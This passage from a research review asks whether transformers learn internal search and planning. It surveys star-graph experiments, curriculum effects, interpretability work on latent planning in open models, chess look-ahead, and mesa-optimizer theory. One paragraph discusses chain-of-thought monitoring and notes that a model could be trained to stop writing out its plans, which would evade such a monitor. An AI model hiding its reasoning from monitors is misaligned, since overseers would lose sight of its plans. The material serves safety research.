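Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of different maximum sizes, with 14 runs from different random starting values for each size. As the maximum size increased, the share of runs that learned the task within 236 million examples fell almost to zero. A lack of layers is unlikely to be the reason, since eight doublings are enough for paths of 256 arrows.

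The team then kept the maximum at 31 vertices and made the networks wider. Wider networks reached a partial solution sooner, but their size had no clear relationship to how much training they needed to find the complete one. The team concludes that making transformers larger will not lead to robust search, but accepts that much larger networks might behave differently. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it varied only width and used one graph size.

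The task was easier to learn when the networks only had to predict the next step of a written depth-first search. Three layers were then enough at every graph size tested, but learning still took longer as the graphs grew. Larger networks learned from fewer examples but used more training compute overall, because each example took more computation.

### The star-graph puzzle

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan introduced star graphs in 2024 as a test that transformers seemed unable to pass. The example graph from the first section is a star graph with two branches of four vertices each. A program numbers the vertices at random, so the numbers don't indicate which branch leads to the goal. With $k$ branches, a network that cannot connect the goal to the right first vertex is correct only $1/k$ of the time.

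An easy way to solve the puzzle without comparing branches is to start at G, find the vertex that leads to it, and continue back through C and B to A. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes this as much simpler than exploring the branches from the start and backing up. A network that works backwards in this way never considers W, so it is not searching by the definition in the first section. It still has to carry out a chain of dependent steps internally, as a search would.

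Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers to write the whole path, but the networks predicted the first vertex no better than chance. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) explains how the standard training method contributes to this. During training, the network sees the correct path up to each vertex it has to predict, so every vertex after the first is a simple lookup. Most of the training signal therefore teaches lookups, and very little teaches the network to trace a whole branch.

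Networks of the same kind can learn the task if they are trained to predict more than the next token. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict two tokens at once, and they learned to work backwards from the goal. An eight-layer transformer showed the same pattern on graphs with five branches. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), eight-layer transformers with the usual training did poorly on all four sizes of star graph. On the largest, only a network that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy.

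Frydenlund found that ordinary next-token training could also work on small star graphs after minor changes to the examples, such as hiding parts of the path, placing the goal partway along a branch, or mixing branches of different lengths. Training on certain branching trees also let networks solve star graphs that they had failed to learn from star graphs alone. Frydenlund thinks each change helps by giving the network practice on shorter parts of the problem. None of the changes worked reliably as the graphs grew.

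One of Frydenlund's failed experiments suggests that choosing a branch was not the hard part. Before giving the path, the networks had to list the first vertex of every branch with its last. This requires following connections but not choosing between branches, yet networks learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They could identify the first vertices and put them in order, but could not pair them with the right last vertices.

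### Training on one depth at a time

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how long a chain of steps a network can discover without practice on shorter chains. They used star graphs and asked only for the first vertex on the correct branch, so the network could not learn to copy later steps instead. Within each training run, all graphs had the same number of branches and the same depth, meaning the number of vertices on each branch. The network got no credit for tracing part of the path.

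They measured accuracy on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

A model counted as having discovered a depth if its skill was significantly above zero for at least one number of branches. The tests started at a depth of three because, with two vertices on each branch, the answer is just the goal's neighbour.

| Model | Training graphs for each setting | Most branches solved at depth 3 | Greatest depth discovered |
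|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 10,000 | 10 | 3 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 10,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 2,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 2,000 | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 10 | 5 |

The small transformer, trained from scratch, could not learn to solve graphs like the one in the first section, which has a depth of four. It first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which amounts to guessing between the branches. On graphs of depth three, its accuracy then jumped to almost 100%. On graphs of depth four, it instead began to memorise the training graphs and never improved on new ones.

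The small transformer had eight layers, and versions with 16 and 32 also failed at a depth of four. Versions with more attention heads or up to four times the width failed too, and some of these did worse at a depth of three.

Scale helped more with breadth than with depth. All the language models could handle ten branches at a depth of three, which the small transformer could not, but 20,000 times as many parameters added only two steps of depth. Even that gain may not come from size alone, because the language models had already learned from huge amounts of text. Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters learned to search to the same depth as Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion, so better training may have helped as much as more parameters.

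The exact limits are also uncertain. At a depth of five, the larger Qwen 3 model succeeded with four or five branches but failed with two, three or ten. GPT-4o succeeded with every number except four. Depth alone would not make two branches harder than five. Luck probably affects which runs succeed, so more runs might have raised some of the limits. GPT-4o also trained on only 100 graphs per setting. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would help much, because the models went from near-perfect scores to guessing when the depth increased by one.

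### Beyond the depths used in training

Models trained on graphs of depth five did better than guessing at depths of up to eight, but models trained directly on depths of six, seven or eight never beat guessing. The models therefore had enough capacity to solve eight-step problems but could not learn to do so from eight-step examples.

The models' mistakes also suggest that they had learned the right method. When Xu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B on problems it could not fully solve, 95% of its wrong answers were vertices further along the correct branch. It had apparently worked back from the goal and stopped before reaching the first vertex. In the small transformer, attention often followed the same route, from the goal in the early layers back towards the start in the later ones.

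Xu and colleagues could not train GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, so they gave it problems with its written reasoning turned off. It reached a depth of five without examples and seven with three solved examples in the prompt. These results reflect what it had learned in earlier training, so they are not directly comparable with the limits for the other models.

Its performance also declined gradually instead of collapsing. Without examples, its average skill was 0.96 at a depth of three, 0.86 at four, 0.46 at five and 0.19 at six. Under the strict criterion for success, the model needed to answer 26 of 100 problems correctly on graphs with ten branches and a depth of six. It answered 25, when guessing would give about ten.

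GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models. As an earlier section described, its successor Astra can follow ten lookups in a row without writing anything. That was a different test, but working backwards through a star graph is also a series of lookups, so current models can probably handle depths greater than seven.

### Easy examples and hard examples

In the two graph studies, Saparov and colleagues' small network handled look-aheads in the teens, while Xu and colleagues' small transformer, which had more layers, could not get past three. Xu and colleagues attribute this apparent conflict to the curriculum, the mixture or order of easy and hard examples. Balanced graphs include look-aheads of every size, so a network can learn to take one step, then repeat it to take more. A network trained only on graphs of depth four has to discover the whole chain at once.

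Comparing the two studies cannot show how much the curriculum contributed, because they differed in other ways too. Saparov's networks trained on new graphs throughout, while Xu's small transformer trained on the same 100,000 repeatedly. Saparov's networks could also attend to later positions. This may have mattered, because Frydenlund found that star graphs became easier when each branch's connections were listed in order, so that the network never needed information from further on in the list.

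Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, isolate its effect with a similar task. A network must follow an item through $k$ pairs of rearrangements of $N$ objects:

$$f(x) = \sigma_k(\pi_k(\cdots\sigma_1(\pi_1(x))\cdots)).$$

The prompt gives the rearrangements $\sigma_i$, but the network has to learn the rearrangements $\pi_i$ from training. Answering many ordinary questions also requires information from both the prompt and training. For example, a prompt might mention that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, a model must already know that quarterbacks play football.

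A transformer needs only $\log_2 k + 1$ layers to compute the answer. But Wang and colleagues prove that if it trains only on problems with all $k$ pairs, the number of examples or the amount of computation must grow exponentially with $k$, roughly as $N^{ck}$ for some constant $c$. Getting the first few steps right does not help on average, because the later rearrangements scramble the result. The proof covers methods that learn from averages over many examples, a standard approximation to how networks train. It holds for networks of any size, so adding parameters or layers would not help.

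If training also includes problems with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $k$ pairs, about $k^4N^6$ examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. If there are five objects and $k$ rises from 4 to 16, the network needs two more layers and the number of examples in this bound rises by a factor of 256. When training uses only hard problems, the requirement rises by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, if $c$ is 1.

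Training can start with the easy problems or mix all the lengths together. When Wang and colleagues mixed them, the layers still learned in order. The first layer learned from one-pair problems, which gave the second layer something useful to combine, and so on. The proof uses a simplified transformer with some of its parameters fixed in advance. The team also trained a standard transformer on 100,000 problems with one, two or four pairs, and it learned the four-pair task. The same design did not learn that task when it trained only on four-pair problems.

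Training compute does not capture this difference. Two developers could train the same network for the same number of operations, but only the one who included easier problems might get a network that can follow the whole chain.

### Teaching the steps in writing

Showing a network the intermediate steps also helps it learn long chains. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path back from the goal before answering. The Qwen models learned this in about 20 training updates and solved graphs of depth 20 almost perfectly. The small transformer also solved most of these graphs, but failed when they had ten branches.

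The team then removed the written steps one at a time, so that the small transformer had to do more of the work internally. With two branches, it eventually solved graphs with a depth of six without writing any steps. The same network had failed at a depth of four when it trained on answers alone, so that training had left some of its capacity unused. With three or more branches, it still could not get past a depth of three, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its small size.

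The discovery limits matter for AI safety because some developers monitor their models by reading what the models write. Xu and colleagues argue that if models cannot learn long plans internally, they will have to write the plans out where a monitor can see them. The experiment with disappearing steps shows a weakness in this argument, since a developer could teach a model to plan in writing and then train it to stop writing its plans out.

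### How far added layers could look ahead

Ma and Sojoudi's paper of November 2026 gives theoretical results about both capacity and learning. For depth-first search, they construct a transformer with $k$ layers that can check, before each written step, whether the goal is within

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps of its current position, for any $k$ of at least three. Each extra layer doubles the distance it can check beyond the first step. With five layers it can look five steps ahead, and with eight it can look 33 steps ahead. Xu's eight-layer transformer discovered a depth of three. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the construction lets positions draw on later parts of the input and allows the width to grow with the number of vertices.

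Their result about learning covers a much simpler two-layer network that moves to any connected vertex it has not yet visited, without checking where that leads. The first layer is fixed, and only part of the second learns. The training examples all use one small graph with its vertices relabelled at random, and they show visits to each neighbour of a central vertex, with a return to the centre after each visit.

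Ma and Sojoudi prove that the network learns a rule that works on every graph with the same number of vertices. One attention head learns to favour unvisited vertices, while another favours backtracking. The signal to explore grows twice as fast as the signal to backtrack, so the network backtracks only when there is nothing left to explore. In an experiment, the network learned to make valid moves on 300 random 16-vertex graphs.

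The paper therefore proves that deep transformers can look far ahead and that training can teach a shallow one to search by writing out its steps, but it does not prove that training would teach a deep one to look ahead internally.

### Graphs a network can learn without searching

Larger networks learn some graph problems better, but this improvement may not require search. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers on one graph at a time. The prompt named two vertices, and the network had to predict whether a path led from one to the other. It was given no list of connections, so it had to learn the graph from examples of which vertices had paths between them.

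Some of the graphs were grids, on which each arrow goes one step up or one step to the right. A network can tell whether a path exists without following any arrows, by giving each vertex two coordinates and checking that neither is smaller at the destination than at the start. On a grid of 100 vertices, the networks were almost perfect, and wider ones did better.

Other graphs consisted of separate chains, where no such simple comparison of positions works. With 100 vertices in ten chains, accuracy on new pairs was only about 80%, and widening the network did not improve it. With 200 or more vertices in ten chains, accuracy rose to almost 100%, probably because each chain then provided more training examples.

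Extra parameters helped most on the graph where a network could replace path-finding with a comparison of coordinates. Comparing coordinates is closer to amortised planning than to internal search. Every network had four layers, so the experiment does not show whether adding more would help.

### Whether star graphs are a fair test

An objection to the star-graph experiments is that real problems are rarely so symmetrical. A programmer who takes a wrong approach may soon see an error message, and an unpromising line in a mathematical proof often looks messy before it fails. Such clues could reward a network for learning part of a search. The randomly numbered vertices also have no meaning, whereas a model may already have learned a lot about the things in a real problem. Frydenlund argues that graph search should not stand in for search in general, because some of its difficulty may come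 from how researchers set up these experiments.

Xu and colleagues accept that real tasks may have clues that make planning easier to discover, but argue that star graphs are useful because they lack such clues, so a model cannot score above chance without tracing the path. They also cite other studies in which language models struggled to combine facts without writing out the steps.

Their reply justifies using star graphs to detect multi-step computation, but not to find the greatest depth that training can teach. Wang and colleagues' theorem suggests that learning is hardest when partial progress earns no reward, and Xu and colleagues designed their task to give none. Ordinary text contains both easy and hard problems, so it may provide a natural curriculum. Researchers have found signs of planning inside language models trained on such text.

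But language models have already had that curriculum, and GPT-4o still reached a depth of only four on star graphs before any special training. Clues can also let a model succeed without planning, as the coordinates did on Roy and Saparov's grids. A model that does better on realistic tasks than on star graphs may have learned either to plan further ahead or to recognise which options look promising.

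## Whether planning inside trained models follows size or depth

Test scores alone often can't show whether a language model planned ahead or recognised a promising option, so researchers also look for plans in its internal numbers. Several teams have found more planning in larger models. But larger models usually have more layers, wider layers and more training compute, so any of these could be the cause.

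### What grows with size in the Qwen 3 models

Much of the evidence comes from Qwen 3, a family of open language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the number of layers in each dense model. All of them learned from the same 36 trillion tokens, so the $6ND$ formula gives their pretraining compute:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
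|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 28 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 28 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4.0 billion | 36 | 8.7 × 10²³ |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.2 billion | 36 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen 3 14B | 14.8 billion | 40 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32.8 billion | 64 | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |

Parameters and compute both grow about 55-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of layers slightly more than doubles. Xu and colleagues found that the 32B model could learn star graphs one step deeper than the 8B model. The larger model has four times as many parameters and nearly twice as many layers, so either difference might explain the extra step.

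The 4B and 8B models offer a better comparison because both have 36 layers. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Ormerod, 2026) lists a width of 2,560 for the 4B model and 4,096 for the 8B model. If the 8B model plans better, the number of layers cannot be the reason, but width, total parameters or training compute could be.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

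Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen 3 models for latent planning with examples like the "accountant" one in the first section. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the word after it will be "accountant".

Their definition requires the model's representation of "accountant" to help cause it to write "an", so it isn't enough that a researcher can read the future word from the model's internal numbers. A model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 isn't planning, even though its future outputs are predictable. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but that isn't planning either, because it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

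The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a", the more common article. Among the models in between, larger ones were better at choosing "an", and the 14B model chose it in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In a similar test, models below 14B could work out that one dog remained after four of five had left, yet still wrote "there are 1 dog", so the smaller models did not fail simply because they didn't know the next word.

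Hanna and Ameisen examined the models with transcoders, which are extra networks trained to imitate parts of a model. A transcoder represents the model's activity with many features, few of which are active at once, so each one is easier to interpret. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" became active before the model produced the article and strengthened other features that make "an" more likely.

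Hanna and Ameisen then switched off the planning features in examples that a model had answered correctly, and it became worse at choosing "an". When they multiplied the features by five in examples it had got wrong, it became much better, but multiplying random features did not help. The planning features had much less effect when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so these features work largely through intermediate steps.

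The 4B and 8B models also responded to these changes, so they seem to have part of the same mechanism. When they wrongly chose "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly chose "an".

These results suggest that extra layers were not the main cause of the improvement. The 8B model did better than the 4B model even though both have the same number of layers, and the 14B model has only four more layers than the 8B model but 80% more parameters. But the task requires looking only one word past the article, so even the smallest model may have had enough layers for it.

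### Carrying a rhyme into the next line

A rhyming couplet calls for a longer plan, because a poet who chooses the last word early can build the line towards it. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 couplets to complete. The 14B model produced a rhyme about 60% of the time, but usually without planning it in advance. Near the end of the second line, it retrieved the rhyming sound from the end of the first.

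To test for preparation, the team suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The 14B model then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. If it had also built the new line towards that rhyme, the rhyme should have been easier to complete from the new line than from the original. The team removed the last word from both lines and had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new sound. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both.

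The larger models did prepare for some short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features while the models continued ordinary stories, and the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading up to the corresponding word.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found stronger evidence of planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The team could get a chosen word into the line in 70% of 25 poems by changing these features. Anthropic has not published the model's size or depth, so this result can't show whether planning follows one or the other.

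In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 14 open models from three families. They used activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. For example, one prompt ended its first line with "fright" and another with "fear". If copying numbers from the "fear" run into the "fright" run made the model rhyme with "fear", those numbers must have influenced its choice of rhyme.

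They copied the numbers either at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it. These are the results for four of the models when they replaced the numbers in every layer:

| Model | Layers | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64 | 76% | 1% |
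| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used information about the rhyme stored at the line break. Around layer 30, five attention heads copied that information from the line's last word to the line break, and the model relied on the copy from then on. The other models kept taking the information from the last word. Ma and Rui could also predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but these models made almost no use of it.

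Neither size nor depth explains this pattern, because Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B have more parameters and more layers than Gemma 3 27B. Within the Gemma family, the behaviour appeared only in the largest model, but that model is also the deepest. Gemma treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while the other families merge them. This might make a difference, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma models also keep them separate.

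The experiment used only five pairs of prompts. It also tested a weaker kind of planning than Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires, because a model can store a rhyme sound at the line break without using it to choose the words that lead up to the rhyme.

### A 16-layer model and a 26-layer model

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) proposed that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a planned word. The evidence came from two small models, Llama 3.2 1B with 16 layers and Gemma 2 2B with 26. Jacopin could make either model write a chosen rhyme by strengthening the right feature just before the last word. Without this intervention, Llama rhymed unreliably.

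In Gemma, possible rhyme words appeared at layer 14 and remained until the output. In Llama, they appeared in layers 11 to 14 and were gone by the last layer. Jacopin concluded that 16 layers might be enough to find a rhyme but not to retain it.

Comparing two models cannot establish such a threshold. Gemma 2 2B also has about twice as many parameters, slightly wider layers, different training data and a different attention design. Even if depth explains the difference, the threshold could be anywhere from 17 to 26 layers.

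Jacopin also skipped some of Gemma's layers. The intact model rhymed in 2 of 10 couplets. It rhymed in none without its last four layers, but a drop from two to zero could easily be chance. It rhymed in 8 of 10 without only the last two, so the two layers before those probably matter. This doesn't show how many layers a different model would need.

In a July 2026 revision, Jacopin downgraded the threshold to a hypothesis and suggested testing it on models that differ in depth but not in training. Having more than 16 layers is not enough for every kind of latent planning, because the two smallest Qwen 3 models have 28 layers and never chose "an".

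### Depth at a fixed number of parameters

Researchers can separate depth from size by training their own models. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues trained models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters for *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023). At each size, they added layers and kept the parameter count constant by narrowing the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer.

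Deeper models predicted text better, but most of the gain came from adding the first few layers. The best depth was 5 layers for the smallest size, 12 for the middle one and 24 for the largest. Beyond a certain depth, the layers became too narrow and performance fell.

The team then tested whether the models could combine familiar elements in new ways. For example, a model that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence had to interpret it as the object. Deeper models generally did better, even among models that predicted text equally well. On three of the four tasks, the benefit levelled off within about six layers.

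Depth hardly helped with sentences that had a new structure, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in training. Even the deepest models consistently failed this part of the test, which is the part most like following a longer chain of steps.

Experiments on problems with many steps have found larger benefits from depth. In another part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu, Li and two co-authors trained models with 4 to 20 layers on artificial school mathematics problems. A 20-layer model with a width of 576 did very well, while a 4-layer model with a width of 1,920 did poorly despite having about twice as many parameters.

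Before writing out their solutions, the models had to work out internally which quantities the question depended on. This is closer to planning than sentence interpretation is, because the model has to work back from a goal to decide what to calculate first. When the training examples included this reasoning in writing, the models needed less depth.

*Beyond Memorization* (2025) directly varied how many steps ahead networks had to predict. The networks were given successive states of a pattern that changed according to a hidden rule, and had to predict a later state without writing out the steps between. Predictions three steps ahead improved as layers were added, up to about 12, but predictions four steps ahead remained poor even with 16. Extra depth helped more than extra width.

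In ordinary text prediction, a wider model can beat a deeper one. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) compared two models with about seven billion parameters each. The one with 32 layers reached a loss of 2.298, and the one with 64 narrower layers reached 2.417. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, the wider model's advantage is about as large as the gain from doubling a model's parameter count. But loss is a poor measure of planning, and the deeper model may have done worse only because it was harder to train.

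The results of comparing depth with width can also depend on other design choices, such as how token positions are encoded in the Countdown experiments of *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*. The controlled experiments suggest that extra layers help most when a model must take several dependent steps without writing them down, if each layer is wide enough and the model learns to use the extra layers during training.

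### How many layers contribute to a plan

Trained language models may not use all their layers for such steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time while the model processed school mathematics problems and measured how much the later layers and the output changed.

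Skipping a layer in the first half changed much of what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half still affected the next token, but had little effect on the tokens after that. The later layers therefore seem mostly to adjust the probabilities of the next token rather than produce intermediate results that the model can reuse.

If a model answers a question by combining several facts in order, it should use its later layers more when the question involves more facts. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this, and models didn't use their later layers more on harder mathematics problems either. They also compared a small Qwen 2.5 model with a deeper one. Each layer of the small model best matched the layer at the same relative position in the deeper model, as if the deeper model were doing the same computation in smaller steps.

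In an analysis of 132 open models that controlled for width, deeper models scored better on benchmarks. The analysis did not account for differences in the amount or quality of training data, so it does not show that depth caused the higher scores.

The under-use of later layers may result from training on ordinary text. When the team trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, the models did use later layers for later steps of a calculation. Among the large models, Qwen 3 32B was an exception to part of the pattern. It seemed to gather information from earlier tokens separately in its early layers and start combining it only at about layer 40 of 64.

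Later studies differ on how common the pattern is. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen 2.5 models under-used their depth at every size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, regardless of training or task difficulty. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested models on stories about family relationships and found that they generally used more layers to combine information when the chain of relationships was longer. Training directly on the task strengthened this effect.

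Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, studied models working as agents, which use tools and respond to the results over several turns. They measured effective depth, the point in the network by which some part of the computation has settled, in three ways. For two mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen 3, each with 30 billion parameters and 48 layers, the results were very different:

| What has settled | Share of the layers needed |
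|---|---|
| Layers mostly reinforce the existing internal numbers instead of reversing them | 0.40–0.42 |
| The predicted probabilities are fairly close to the final ones | 0.92–0.94 |
| The five likeliest tokens overlap enough with the final five | 0.94–0.98 |

These results are compatible, because a model could settle on the general direction of its answer by layer 20 and on the exact words only near the end. But they mean there is no single answer to how much of its depth a model uses. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) uses another measure, based on how similar the internal numbers are from layer to layer. This measure is below 0.05 for models with at least seven billion parameters, but the paper warns that this does not mean they use only a few layers.

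Cui and Luo also found that skipping a layer disturbed more of the later layers as an agent's task went on. They took this as evidence that agents use more depth when planning becomes more complicated. But for each pair of layers they recorded the largest disturbance at any position in the text. Later turns have more text, so part of the increase could come from taking the maximum over more positions.

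None of these measures can show whether a model is searching. A model might use all its layers to refine a familiar answer, or compare two actions in only a few layers.

### Look-ahead in a 15-layer chess network

Researchers have found clearer signs of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network can suggest a move without a search program. The version they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. It has one token position for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it computes about each square.

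Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested the network on puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered version with a different solution. They then used activation patching to copy the network's internal numbers for one square, at one layer, from its run on the altered puzzle into its run on the original, and measured how much less likely it became to choose the right move.

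Most squares had little effect. The exceptions were the square that differed between the two puzzles and the destination squares of the correct first and third moves. The third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply, so the network's choice depended on a move still two turns away. The team doesn't know why the square of the opponent's reply mattered less.

The team also found attention heads that carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. One of them is in layer 12, so the network uses this information quite late in choosing its move.

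*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended this work to longer sequences and found that the network could use information about board states up to seven moves ahead, depending on the starting position. It also found evidence that the network considers more than one possible line of play. This is close to the first section's definition of internal search.

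The look-ahead does not always decide the move, however. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network seems to find the right move partway through its layers and then plays a different one. It repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and concludes that the look-ahead can work normally even when the network's learned preferences about which moves are usually good override it.

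Leela has fewer layers than the Llama model that Jacopin thought too shallow to commit to a rhyme. It also has about a sixth as many parameters as the smallest Qwen 3 model, which never prepared for "accountant". The Sokoban network that forms and revises plans is smaller still. Chess and Sokoban reward look-ahead far more often than ordinary text does, so the training task may matter more for planning than size or depth. The comparison is rough because the games also have fixed rules and a board that fits the network's design.

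A network can use more or less of its depth while its size stays the same. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) kept a chess network's parameters fixed and changed only the skill level it was set to play at. At higher skill levels, the network relied on deeper attention layers. The paper compares this with an earlier finding that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise.

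## Whether greater capacity makes a learned optimizer more likely

The chess and Sokoban networks learned to look ahead in games that reward it. Some arguments about AI risk include the broader prediction that as developers build larger networks for all kinds of tasks, training will produce networks that search for ways to reach a goal, whether or not anyone intended this.

### Bottle caps and optimizers

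*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) is the standard account of how this could happen. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. Training is an optimizer by this definition because it searches through parameter values for ones that reduce the error. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is called a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer.

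Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the calculation inside it, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself searches for nothing. Two networks could give identical answers to every question even though only one of them is an optimizer. A chess network that played entirely from learned judgements, with no search, would not be an optimizer, however well it played.

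The Sokoban network comes closer to the definition, but it is hard to say whether it represents an objective separately from the way it plays. Hubinger and colleagues accept that "optimizer" has no general, precise definition, so some cases will remain unclear.

### Four conditions that involve capacity

Hubinger and colleagues use theoretical arguments rather than experiments to suggest several conditions that should make learned optimizers more or less likely. Four of these conditions involve capacity, and each corresponds to a different measure of it.

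A network can become an optimizer only if some setting of its parameters would make it one. Learned optimizers should therefore be more likely in networks that can express a wider range of algorithms, provided that training favours search. Size alone does not guarantee this range, since a table that stores a separate answer for every input will never search, however large it is. Serial depth is the closest measure of the range, because extra layers allow longer chains of dependent steps.

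Training also tends to favour simple programs, which could make search more likely. A general method for solving mazes is shorter than the directions through one long maze, so a training process with a strong bias towards short descriptions might produce a general maze solver even if it used only one maze. By this argument, fewer parameters would make a learned optimizer more likely, because a smaller network has to compress what it learns more.

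A penalty on running time should make a learned optimizer less likely. Search takes time whenever the network runs, so training under such a penalty should favor rules of thumb worked out in advance. A standard transformer has a strict limit on sequential computation because it must produce an output after its last layer. Recurrent iterations raise that limit.

A network with memory between steps also has more time to compute, because it can save intermediate results and continue from them. Hubinger and colleagues had recurrent networks in mind, but in most of today's language models the nearest equivalent is reasoning tokens.

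*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished forum post from 2025, points out a weakness in the argument from simplicity. A search program is short if it can repeat the same instructions in a loop. A brain can reuse its circuits in this way, but a standard transformer uses each layer's parameters at only one stage of a forward pass, so it has to learn every round of a search separately. The post's author withdrew this objection after reading that simplified transformers can learn something close to a step of gradient descent, the method that trains them, but later revived it because that result came from very particular training problems.

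The objection applies more to successive rounds of search than to parallel work. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position in the text, so it could evaluate several branches at once without learning a separate method for each. The objection is also much weaker if the network loops or writes out its search as text. Switching to looped models would therefore do more to make search a simple solution than adding the same number of separate layers.

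Even a simple search procedure may be hard to learn, although *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* showed that transformers can learn one on small graphs if they are trained on the right examples. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that the amount of data a model needs to learn to combine facts internally grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task.

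### The argument from animal brains

The comparison with animals offers a shorter route to the same prediction:

1. Animals with larger brains plan more flexibly.
2. Artificial networks have a counterpart of brain size.
3. Developers are increasing it.
4. Therefore trained networks will come to search internally for ways to reach goals.

The first premise is that brain size correlates with planning ability, and much of the evidence for it comes from tasks that require restraint rather than planning. The argument depends on the stronger claim that larger brains cause better planning. But the need to plan could instead have led to larger brains. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so a species might evolve a larger brain only where planning is already useful. Developers, by contrast, enlarge networks whether or not the training tasks call for planning.

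The second and third premises depend on which counterpart one chooses:

| Counterpart of brain size | Recent growth | What the argument would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | About twofold a year, if it keeps pace with training text | Networks that store more but have no more steps for search |
| Training compute | About fivefold a year in leading models | Better plans, from either search or learned judgement |
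| Serial depth | About 22% a year, at that rate of growth in compute | Slightly longer internal searches |
| Recurrent iterations | Uneven, since many models do not loop | Longer internal searches in models that loop |
| Reasoning tokens | Rapid since late 2024 | Much longer searches, mostly in text |

The fastest-growing measures are not the ones that most directly lengthen an internal search. The argument is invalid if "brain size" means parameter count in the third premise and serial depth in the conclusion.

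The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true, because evolution and training put different pressures on what they produce. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and suggest that it favours compact methods such as search. Training sets a network's parameters directly. A species can evolve a larger brain without a larger genome, so the pressure to compress remains, but a network with ten times as many parameters has ten times as many numbers in which training can store answers.

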